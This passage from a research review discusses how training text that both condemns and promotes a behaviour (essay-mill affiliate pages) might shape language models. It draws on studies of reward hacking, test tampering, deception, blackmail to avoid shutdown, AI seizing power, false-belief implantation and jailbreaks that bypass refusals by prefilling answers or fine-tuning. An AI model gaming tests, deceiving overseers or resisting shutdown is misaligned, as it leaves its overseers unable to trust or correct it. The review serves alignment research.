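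They also cite an alcohol program in which junior high school students practiced refusing drinks. Afterward, the students believed drinking was more common among their classmates than they had thought before. This suggests measuring how common a model thinks a practice is, as well as whether it calls the practice wrong. After training on many pages that mention "thousands of students", a model might overestimate how many students pay for coursework, even if it still condemned doing so.

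The park's managers kept their old signs after they heard the results. Visitors had told rangers that news of large-scale theft would make them less likely to steal, but the experiment found the opposite. People can be wrong about how a message affects them, and there is no reason to expect a language model to be better at describing the effects of its own training, so researchers would have to test what it does.

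In other ways the analogy is weak. No sign told visitors where to buy petrified wood, so the experiment had no equivalent of the ranked list. The complaint about thefts stated no rule, whereas a condemn-and-promote page states the rule and undercuts it in the same text. The psychological explanation depends on motives, such as wanting other people's approval, but a model in pretraining isn't deciding whether to take anything, and its loss depends only on the next token.

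The timing also differs. Visitors walked onto the path right after reading a sign, which is closer to putting a sentence in a model's prompt than to training on it months earlier. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how large any effect on a model would be. We can still hypothesize that a text can teach how common something is while condemning it, and that these two lessons can influence behavior in different directions.

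### Learning which sources to believe

Affiliate pages might do less damage if models learned to rely on them less. A model could in principle learn which kinds of text help it predict other text, and then learn more from those. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with made-up sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

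The researchers started with facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, or alias. The training data contained questions and answers about the aliases, along with "definitions" that matched aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if one identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag contradicted the answers. The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on this mixture.

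In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and gave it no answers that would confirm or contradict them. When they then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those with the reliable tag. It had learned to rely more on definitions with that tag, even though the second stage didn't reward this, since the model could predict both sets of definitions about equally well. The researchers call the effect *implicit meta-learning* because the model learned something about how to learn without any special procedure to teach it.

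*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers the explanation that models infer likely causes of the text they see. If other text supports a source's statements, the model infers that the source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no conclusive explanation, though they saw some signs that training adjustments for reliable definitions and for their matching answers pointed in similar directions.

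The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, which suggests that it could be stronger in today's much larger models. But it weakened as the researchers used more examples for each adjustment to the model. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, a tag that the model had never seen before sometimes worked better than the reliable one, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. All the data was artificial, and the researchers say that the important next step is to test real training data.

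Even if the effect occurs in pretraining, it might not work against affiliate pages. In this experiment, "reliable" meant consistent with other text in the training data. Affiliate articles are often consistent with each other, as Gibson and colleagues found with lists of nudify sites. If few other pages mention Quillmoor, nothing contradicts its 9.6 and forty other affiliates support it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model because so much text seems to support them. They also found that when a tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition was consistent. A site with mostly sound advice about studying could therefore lead a model to treat its one page of rankings as reliable.

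*Believe It or Not* (2025) provides some direct evidence against the idea that models judge sources by reputation during training. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents, to make models believe false facts. Making the people and institutions in the documents real and well known, fictional, or absent did not strongly affect what the models came to believe. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the false fact clearly. This need not contradict the experiment with tags, in which the model saw evidence that one source was often wrong. But it suggests that a respectable name on a page may count for less in training than the repetition that affiliate marketers produce.

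Models also seem poor at judging sources that appear in the prompt, where the task should be easier. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after reading a claim from a given source. The size of the change barely correlated with the source's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07), where 1 is a perfect correlation. Bigger and newer models were better at recognizing true claims, but no better at recognizing reliable sources. When the researchers asked models to rate each source first, the changes followed those ratings fairly well (0.46). Much of the problem was that the ratings were wrong. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that every model it tested preferred information with a named source to information without one, so merely naming a source may help a claim.

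Word order could also affect which facts a model learns. In the experiment with tags, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect this with the *reversal curse*, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". If that applies here, an article stating that Quillmoor is the best essay service might help a model describe Quillmoor but not name it when someone asks for the best service. A ranked list under the heading "Best essay services" puts the description before the name, which is the order needed to answer that question.

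### Whether post-training makes the question moot

People rarely talk to a base model, and an assistant doesn't normally sound like an affiliate marketer. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* presents a theory of why: a model learns to simulate many kinds of character in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, what marketers write may hardly affect how the assistant talks, because post-training selects a different character.

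The mixture formula makes the objection more precise. Suppose post-training cuts the chance that the marketer is "speaking" to 2%, even when the question contains the word "best", and gives the other 98% to the Assistant. If the Assistant never names a service, the model as a whole will name one about 1.8% of the time. If the Assistant names one half the time, the figure is about 51%. The model's overall rate then depends almost entirely on how the Assistant behaves, which developers can shape directly.

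This objection is strong against the idea that an assistant would imitate the pages, but weaker against the other possible lessons. The names and prices of services are available to every character the model can simulate, so an Assistant that decides to answer will draw on whatever the pages taught. The joint pattern of condemning and promoting might also survive, because many assistants handle awkward requests in a similar way, by stating an objection and then giving people what they asked for. Developers who reward answers for being both responsible and helpful could reinforce this pattern by accident. The model can also write in the marketer's voice again when the context calls for it. Blackbox.ai users called for that voice when they asked for articles "ready to rank on Google".

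It is also unclear how much of an assistant's behavior the theory explains, which *The persona selection model* calls an important open question. In the discussion under the post, one critic argues that much of the evidence would have seemed to fit the theory whatever the results. In one set of experiments, for example, models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated ways, and supporters say the models had inferred a malicious author. The critic replies that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the models had stayed well behaved, supporters could have said they had inferred a careless author. One of the post's authors answers that the training examples did point to malice, because they looked egregious, with security holes added for no apparent reason.

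The same dispute could arise over condemn-and-promote pages, since their author might be a cynical marketer or someone who dislikes cheating but needs the income. If a model trained on them began to recommend sellers, one could say it had inferred the first kind of author, and if it became stricter about cheating, the second. To test the theory on these pages, researchers would have to commit to one prediction before training the model.

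## Experiments with documents that describe or disapprove of a behavior

Researchers have run tests of this kind, though with text they created for the purpose. Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which *Believe It or Not* used to implant false facts. The method starts with a detailed description of a world in which a chosen claim is true. A language model lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news stories and textbooks, then drafts thousands of them and revises each one. The model under study trains on these documents as it would in pretraining, and the researchers then test how its answers have changed.

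The documents don't appear in the prompt during the test. If they still affect the answer, the model has done *out-of-context reasoning*, which means acting on facts from its training that are absent from the prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including the facts that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so a model had to combine the two facts to reply in German.

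The models failed when the training data only repeated each description in the same words. With 300 paraphrases of each description, they succeeded if the prompt named the chatbot, and sometimes if it named only the company. Larger models did better. A marketer who rewords an article fifty times to get past duplicate filters may therefore also make its contents easier for a model to use.

*Tell, don't show* (2023) studied training data in which statements conflicted with the pattern that the examples followed. The statements still shifted the models' predictions, and the researchers ruled out simple word matching as the cause. The effect grew with model size, but much less than performance on many other tests does. A page that condemns a harm while promoting it contains a conflict of the same general kind, so a sentence of disapproval could have some effect even when the rest of the page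 contradicts it.

### Three kinds of statement

A disapproving sentence can call a claim false, call an act wrong, or deny that someone does it. The differences matter, but the three are easy to confuse, and most experiments have tested only one of them.

| Kind of statement | Example | Does the invented page contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim is false | "Quillmoor is neither fast nor discreet." | No. It presents its claims about sellers as true |
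| An act is wrong | "Handing in work that someone else wrote is dishonest." | Yes |
| An agent does not do it | "Most students never pay for an essay." | No. It implies the opposite, with its "thousands of students" |

Web pages that condemn a harm while promoting it resemble experimental documents that call an act wrong. Experiments on false claims still help predict what a model would learn about the sellers, and experiments on what an agent does are relevant to the descriptive norm, meaning what people commonly do.

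### Documents about what Claude does

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which tested whether documents about this behavior could change how often a model did it. They describe the work as preliminary.

They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents. One set described a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other described a world in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Both sets used words about hacking and machine learning at similar rates, so exposure to the vocabulary alone could not explain a difference between the models trained on them.

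The two sets of documents differed in more than whether Claude hacks. The documents in which it hacks totaled 149.9 million tokens, and the denials totaled 92.3 million. The first set also drew on three extra facts that linked seeking reward to hacking. Hu and colleagues think the difference in size mattered little, because most of the change in hacking came within about the first 59 million tokens. The extra facts may have mattered more, especially for how the models reasoned about reward.

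The researchers then gave the models tasks that could elicit hacking. One asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a response counted as hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down its reported problems. The researchers told the models that nobody overseeing them could see the scratchpad where they wrote their reasoning. Other language models judged both the response and the reasoning. Some criteria for hacking were vague enough that a harmless answer could meet them, which may explain some of the hacking measured before the models were trained on the documents.

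The table shows the largest model in the main series, called XL, and a separate model called Haiku.

| Model and measure | Before | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In both models, hacking moved in the direction that the documents described. Reasoning about reward became more common after both sets of documents, even the denials, which made hacking itself less common. After the denials, the rate of such reasoning rose very slightly in Haiku but more than quadrupled in XL.

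Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to particular claims in the documents that said Claude never hacks. Some of these documents explained this by arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, so the model read many positive statements connecting its behavior to reward. Learning from such statements is different from learning a behavior because a text denied it, and it could also happen with pages that condemn a harm while promoting it. For example, an article that condemns essay mills can teach a model to connect a looming deadline with buying an essay.

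Two models did not follow the pattern. In model L, the documents in which Claude hacks did not increase hacking, and the researchers don't know why. In the small S model, the denials did not reduce hacking. Between 10% and 15% of that model's responses were off topic before the training, which probably hid any effect. The judge also counted cases in which S was only reciting facts from the documents, so S seemed to reason about reward more after training on the denials.

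The researchers gave Haiku simple reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, to see how far the effects spread. The version trained on documents in which Claude hacks became more deceptive and more likely to agree with a user's politics. It tried to tamper with the tests grading its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents and 0.01% after training on documents denying that Claude hacks.

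More realistic post-training removed most of these effects. Supervised training on conversations and, separately, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers each reduced tampering to about zero. Both also removed the increase in deception, except in one version of the reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning stood at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Slight increases in ordinary hacking remained after every method, although some could be due to chance. The reduction from the denials persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training. Developers normally use both methods in sequence, which would probably weaken the effects further.

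A model that seems unaffected by its pretraining text might still respond differently to later training. In another experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, after which the models rarely reasoned about reward, and then put them in an environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those whose pretraining text described Claude as hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the rest.

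These results probably overstate the effect web pages could have on a model. The documents discussed the model by name and made up a large block of text at the end of training. Essay-mill pages don't describe what Claude does, and the "thousands of students" they mention are people, whose reasons for acting differ from a model's. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that models absorb only a text's vocabulary, since two sets of documents with similar words had opposite effects on hacking.

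### Documents marked as false

*Believe It or Not* examined how deeply models believe claims they learn from synthetic documents. The researchers judged *belief depth* by whether a model applies a claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally in a way that resembles genuine knowledge. In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, separately on each of 24 false claims, using 40,000 documents about the claim mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from conceivable recent events to an obviously false law of gravity.

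One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers tested whether the model would use this claim by asking for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether the model would keep believing the claim by warning it that it had just learned something false, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. The model kept most of its false beliefs but gave up some of the most absurd ones. When the researchers put a false claim in the prompt instead, the model often used it but tended to give it up when challenged.

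The evidence from inside the models was more mixed. Simple detectors trained to separate true statements from false ones usually classed the new beliefs as true. A stricter test on a smaller model could still distinguish most of them from genuine knowledge. It failed on claims that were among the most plausible, namely all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

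The researchers also tried telling the model that the documents were false. Some documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. Others also explained which parts were wrong. These notices weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones, even though the model, when asked directly, could tell from the notice that a document was false.

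Claims about a seller's speed or discretion are plausible, and few other pages contradict them. A notice reading "we may earn a commission" is much milder than one declaring the whole document false. It therefore seems unlikely to stop a model from learning that Quillmoor is fast and discreet, even if the notice survives text extraction.

The researchers did prevent belief by training the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true. Without that instruction, the model no longer expressed the claims. They suggest that it had learned them as part of a role, separate from its usual truthful answers. The method was less effective in documents than in conversations, and an affiliate article contains no such instruction.

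*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also connected claims to a cue, by training a model on documents with the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. The beliefs were stronger than those from prompting alone, but the model often abandoned them when someone argued against them. The training used only 200 to 500 documents per fact, while the ordinary synthetic-document training it was compared with used 10,000, so the cue may not be the only reason the beliefs were weak.

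An informal research note from 2026 tested whether warning that documents about reward hacking are false keeps a model from learning their content. Its author took synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests and had a language model add warnings, at the start and end, that the contents were false. One group of copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, trained on the original documents, another on the versions with warnings, and a third on neither. When asked general questions about reward hacking, both groups that had trained on the documents mentioned the methods much more often than the third group, so the warnings had not kept the model from learning the content.

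The author then trained the models with reinforcement learning on flawed coding problems, where cheating could be rewarded. Models from both document groups learned to cheat, at broadly similar rates, while the third group did not. The models that cheated mostly used an easier method than the ones in the documents. This suggests that the documents made models more inclined to look for shortcuts, but the third group is a poor comparison because it spent much of its training learning to keep its answers short.

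The evidence is also limited, because each group had only two runs and the cheating rates varied between them. Before reinforcement learning, average scores on several tests of misbehavior were 0.062 and 0.142 for the runs with the original documents and 0.147 and 0.073 for those with warnings, so which group looked worse depended on the run. The note is therefore better evidence that warnings don't stop a model from learning what the documents say than that they leave its behavior unchanged.

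### Corrections and the wording of a claim

A publisher can also correct a false statement by rewriting it instead of attaching a warning. Tian and Rizoiu tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), using real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts blamed the fires on more than 180 arrested arsonists. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, 24 of whom had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

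The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions, or neutral text, and then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the misleading posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson. The corrected posts led to 3 such answers and the neutral text to 1. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, so the models often raised the subject themselves. The misleading passages made up only about 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of the training tokens, but they were concentrated in a short training run.

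Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. To find out whether the number or the wording led the model to repeat the false story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied each separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrest in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the number 183 but accurately described legal charges led to no false claims of arrest. The model had learned the relationship described in the text, regardless of the number.

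This suggests that removing the scores from the invented page would do little if the text still presented Quillmoor as the sensible choice for a student short of time. It also suggests that sincerely rewriting the page could work, but adding a warning at the top wouldn't.

Correcting a model afterward may be harder. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities and then on the true ones. Afterward the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but scored only 10.8%, slightly below chance, in a guessing game that relied on the same facts. Models trained on the true capitals without first seeing the false ones scored 88.4%. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web. A model that answers a direct question correctly may not use the same knowledge elsewhere,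 which is another reason to measure recommendations separately from verdicts.

### Documents that call an act wrong

The experiments so far concerned facts, and *Believe It or Not* acknowledges that it did not cover beliefs about norms. Text about how an AI ought to behave can affect a model when nothing in the text encourages the opposite behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

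The researchers tried documents about what Anthropic wants from Claude, what Claude tends to do and what Claude prefers. These categories are close to the distinction between stated and descriptive norms, but the published comparison was between documents and conversations. Documents taught the constitution's content better than conversations did in all three categories. The researchers also noticed that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. A model can therefore learn a set of values as facts about someone without fully adopting them. In the same way, it could learn that an essay-mill page's author disapproves of cheating without adopting that disapproval.

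Documents about norms can also affect what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model documents that explained the same taste in cheese, one set by a preference for affordable things and the other by a fondness for American ones. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy tended to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second leaned toward pro-American political opinions. The documents had much less effect without the conversations.

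If this applies to web text, the reasons pages give for disapproving of essay mills could affect how a model interprets its later training to refuse. The invented page gives a real reason, unfairness to classmates, but then shows the reader how to set it aside, so a model might just as easily conclude that the objection is a formality.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) is the closest of these experiments to the pages in question because it tested disapproval placed next to the thing disapproved of, in this case computer code with security flaws. Some training examples presented the flawed code as correct, while others surrounded it with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "BAD PRACTICE". All the training sets also contained clean code. Enkhbayar then asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, for programs that could plausibly contain such flaws.

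| Training text | Outputs with the flawed code |
|---|---|
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as in news or fiction | 23.3% |
| No further training | 16.7% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made little difference to how often the model wrote flawed code. Every output from the model trained on them included the warning format. It had learned to write "DO NOT USE" and then supply the code.

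Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context and not why it is there. That is too broad a claim to rest on one small model and one kind of code, and it is hard to reconcile with the effects of the denials about Claude. The samples may also have been small, since every rate in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, which would fit 30 outputs per condition. A comparison of that size could easily miss a moderate benefit from the warnings, and the increase after descriptions without code could be chance. The large difference between the first two rows and the rest is much less likely to be.

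Another reason to expect little protection from the disapproval on the invented page is that it condemns handing in bought work, which a chatbot can't do. The page also demonstrates recommending a seller, which a chatbot can do, and never criticizes that. Enkhbayar's warnings, by contrast, applied to the code that followed them, and the model later had to write code. A model could follow every warning on the invented page and still give a student the names of three sellers.

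### Commentary that ties an act to a context

More explicit commentary can help. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues wrote documents in which an AI behaves badly inside a research mode marked by an invented word. In one, the AI reassures someone with symptoms of a heart attack. A researcher then explains in a note why this is dangerous and adds that outside the research mode the AI would have urged the person to get emergency care.

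O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of such documents. They then trained it to give risky advice, with the invented word in the prompt, and tested it without the word. It gave bad advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model given the same later training but no documents. On a range of other tests, misbehavior fell from 41% to 17%. The model had evidently learned something from the documents about when to behave badly.

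The benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the risky training brought back some of the bad behavior even without the invented word. These documents also stated exactly which context the behavior belonged to. An equivalent affiliate page would have to explain that a paid marketer wrote its ranking and that an honest adviser would not have written it.

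The leak across contexts seems to be a common problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for the broader misbehavior that can follow training on insecure code. One remedy was to mix the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when a prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

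Pages that condemn a harm while promoting it would make up far less than 20% of pretraining text. The experiment also used conversations in which the assistant misbehaved, so we can infer little about web pages from its rates. But it shows that a model can pass general tests and still behave differently when the wording of a question resembles the bad examples. Someone checking whether a model had learned the affiliate pattern would need to include prompts that sound like affiliate headlines.

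Another remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers request or permit the bad behavior in the training prompt, then remove that instruction afterward. The aim is for the model to attribute the behavior to the instruction and behave normally without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way rarely misbehaved by default but had still learned how, since telling them "You are evil" brought the misbehavior out. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts of a similar form could do the same even when they meant the opposite. In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, the prompt "You write secure code" brought out misbehavior in a model trained on insecure code.

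## Pretraining experiments that remove, rewrite or label harmful text

Most of those experiments trained a nearly finished model on a concentrated set of documents. Models normally encounter web pages earlier in training, thinly scattered among hundreds of billions of other tokens. A few research groups have come closer to these conditions by training models from scratch on several versions of the same text, with the harmful parts removed, rewritten or labeled.

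### Five versions of the same training data

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on educational web pages, math, code and other text. Before training, two classifiers gave each page a safety score from 0, for text suitable for any audience, to 5, for material such as hate speech or instructions for crimes. The researchers used the higher of the two scores because they preferred a false alarm to a missed harm.

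They then built up the training data in steps. One model trained on all the pages, unchanged, and a second trained only on pages that scored 0. For the third, a language model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 as educational material, such as textbook chapters and podcast scripts. The fourth model's data also included dialogues made from the worst pages, in which one person asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. For the last, the researchers turned such dialogues into articles like those on educational websites, and called these articles moral education.

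All the models then had the same training as assistants, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this training, attack success rates were near zero for both the standard and the safety-pretrained models. The differences appeared after further training on grade-school math problems. These problems are harmless, but training on harmless data is known to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the math training |
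|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Dropping every page with any sign of harm made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues explain that a model with no experience of unsafe text hasn't learned how to respond to it. Average scores on standard tests of general ability stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% in the four conditions they reported.

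In the paper's figures, adding rewritten pages to the safest ones lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 percentage points, adding refusals lowered it by 8.5, and adding moral education lowered it by 5.1. The paper nevertheless describes moral education as the step with the largest gain. Rewriting is also the step most relevant to this report, because it changed the attitude in text about a harm.

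Each step added new material as well as a new attitude, so some of the benefit might come from training on more text about sensitive subjects, whatever its tone. The refusals also closely resemble the test, in which the model has to decline a harmful request. And because the researchers added the steps in only one order, the table can't show what moral education would do by itself.

The "safest" pages may also have contained promotion. The scoring instructions cover topics such as profanity, violence, illegal activity and bad medical advice, but not cheating on coursework. A classifier could reasonably give the invented page a 0, and the page would then stay in the training data unchanged.

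### Every sentence had to be safe by itself

One page the researchers rewrote was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption described the victims' bodies and mentioned that such postcards had been popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of American history and had to do with racism.

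The rewriting prompts required the text to explain, next to each sensitive idea, why the idea was sensitive, and required every sentence to be safe even if read in isolation. Maini and colleagues arrived at these requirements by trial and error. An earlier prompt had asked for a disclaimer followed by a rephrased text, but the results were often wordy and left out important points. They rejected that version because of its writing quality, so their choice isn't evidence about what a model would learn from text with one disclaimer at the top.

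The list on the invented page fails the second condition because "Fast and discreet. **Try Quillmoor**" is an advertisement when read alone, despite the condemnation a few lines earlier. A version that passed might explain that essay companies advertise discretion because their customers could be expelled. It would have no scores or buttons, and probably no company names. The rewriting in *Safety Pretraining* therefore both added disapproval and removed whatever a reader could use to do harm, while a condemn-and-promote page adds disapproval but leaves the usable material in.

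In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment that shows what can happen when a rewrite adds disapproval but keeps the useful detail. They invented drugs and their effects, some of them dangerous. They counted a statement as harmful only if it started from a bad outcome and named a drug that causes it, because a poisoner could use it to choose a drug. They counted statements about a drug's side effects as harmless because a patient might need them. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this material and taught each model to refuse requests for ways to hurt someone.

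All the models refused when asked directly. To get around the refusals, the researchers either wrote the first words of the model's answer or gave the model some harmless extra training.

| Treatment of the harmful statements | Success after writing the first words | Success after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten to call the outcome dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |

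Even with the statements removed, a model that had read that a drug causes heart failure could often work backward from the illness to the drug. Rewriting the statements worked less well than removing them, presumably because the new text still contained the answer. When the researchers also removed every mention of a dangerous outcome, both attacks almost always failed, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.46% to 53.89%.

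These were tiny models in an artificial world, so the result may not hold for ordinary text. But it resolves an apparent contradiction with *Safety Pretraining*, where rewriting helped. The Duluth rewrite kept the history and dropped the details that made the caption disturbing, whereas the drug rewrite kept the one detail a poisoner needs. A page that calls essay mills dishonest and then names three of them is more like the drug rewrite.

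### Labels

A developer can also leave harmful text in place and label it. An early example is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), in which Korbak and colleagues automatically scored each sentence or line of the training documents and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model was still trained to predict both kinds of text. To generate text, the researchers gave the model the "good" marker, and it continued with the kind of text that had usually followed that marker in training.

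Maini and colleagues used a single marker to flag content that might be unsafe. They inserted it at random points, only in pages that their classifiers had judged unsafe, until it made up 5% of the text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. As the model writes, their search method keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, discards the half where it is most likely, and chooses among the rest in the normal way.

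With the complete method, the attack success rate after the math training fell to 8.4%. This required labels from the start of training; when the researchers added them only during later fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

The finished model from *Safety Pretraining* did worse under harsher tests. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues trained it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It then complied with more than 75% of new harmful requests, and with more than 60% even when they used the search method. They point out that a marker at a random position may come before the harmful passage, so it can't work as a judgment on what the model has just written.

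Their own method adds a verdict after about every hundred words and follows each "unsafe" verdict with an end-of-document marker, which teaches the model to stop. A model of the same size trained this way complied with only 7% of requests after the same attack. That result required the company running the model to mix some safety examples into the attacker's data and to prompt the model for a verdict. Without those two protections, the figure was 79.5%.

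A model could learn from a label to treat the accompanying text as suspect, but the label is useful because it appears only with harmful text. "We do not condone it" would make a poor label because university websites and newspapers also call contract cheating dishonest. A developer who steered a model away from text with such sentences would also steer it away from honest sources.

Steering a model toward responsible-sounding openings could make its answers worse. Korbak and colleagues' "good" marker worked because good text followed it in the training data. On affiliate pages, a responsible-sounding opening is followed by a ranked list of services. If such pages were common in the training data, a model that began its answer by calling essay mills dishonest could be more likely to then name some.

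The ethics comment at the end of the invented page is closer to the verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data*, since it comes after the list. But it tells readers to treat the essay as a study aid, which doesn't mark the list as harmful. A model continuing the page would also have named the sellers before reaching the comment.

### When to begin

*Safety Pretraining* applied its changes to the training text throughout training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, tested whether this was the best schedule. They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. One model trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and labels from the start. Two began with only safe pages, and the other material was added after 20% of training for one and 60% for the other. A fourth trained on only safe pages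 throughout.

The best time to start depended on how the researchers later generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest base models, and starting at about 20% worked best after the math training. With the search method that avoids the warning marker, starting immediately was generally better, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker goes with. But against an attack that automatically searches for strings of characters that make a model comply, the search method worked better in models that had started after 20% or 60%.

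With ordinary sampling, the base model that trained only on safe pages was the least safe, which agrees with the 43.8% in the earlier study. It also scored 6.0% on a trivia test, compared with 12.7% for the model that trained with the rewritten pages from the start, although the two had similar averages over seven tests.

An earlier start also meant more rewritten pages and refusals in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most of this material weren't consistently the safest, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. They offer only hypotheses about other causes. For example, a model may learn more from safety material once it has a basic grasp of language.

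If order matters for text that developers add on purpose, it could also matter for affiliate pages. Most of these pages would appear in the main part of pretraining, since developers tend to reserve the final stages for text they consider better. A page's influence might then depend partly on whether a later filter misclassifies it as good advice and admits it to those final stages.

### Stories about what an AI chooses

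*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether a model trained on many stories about AIs deceiving people or seizing power becomes more likely to choose such actions itself. The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used word lists to remove documents about AI, which took out 9.3% of the main training data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents that made up about 1% of the total. The AI makes a harmful choice in one model's added documents and a good choice in the other's.

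The researchers tested the models with two groups of questions. Each question described a situation to an AI assistant and offered two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. For each question in the first group, the researchers had used language models to write thousands of documents about similar situations. They produced none for the second group, which came from a textbook on AI safety, so that group tested whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

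| Training data | Harmful choices, situations like those in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples reduced harmful choices by more than 30 points on both groups of questions, while the bad examples increased them by only six points on the first group and not at all on the second. The bad examples may have had little effect because ordinary web text already contained plenty of stories about dangerous AI.

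In many of the good stories, the AI considers a harmful action and decides against it, and the document explains why. The AI's words and actions are consistent, so a model could learn the same lesson from either. The researchers think this is one reason the stories did better than removal, which left the model with almost no examples of an AI in a difficult situation.

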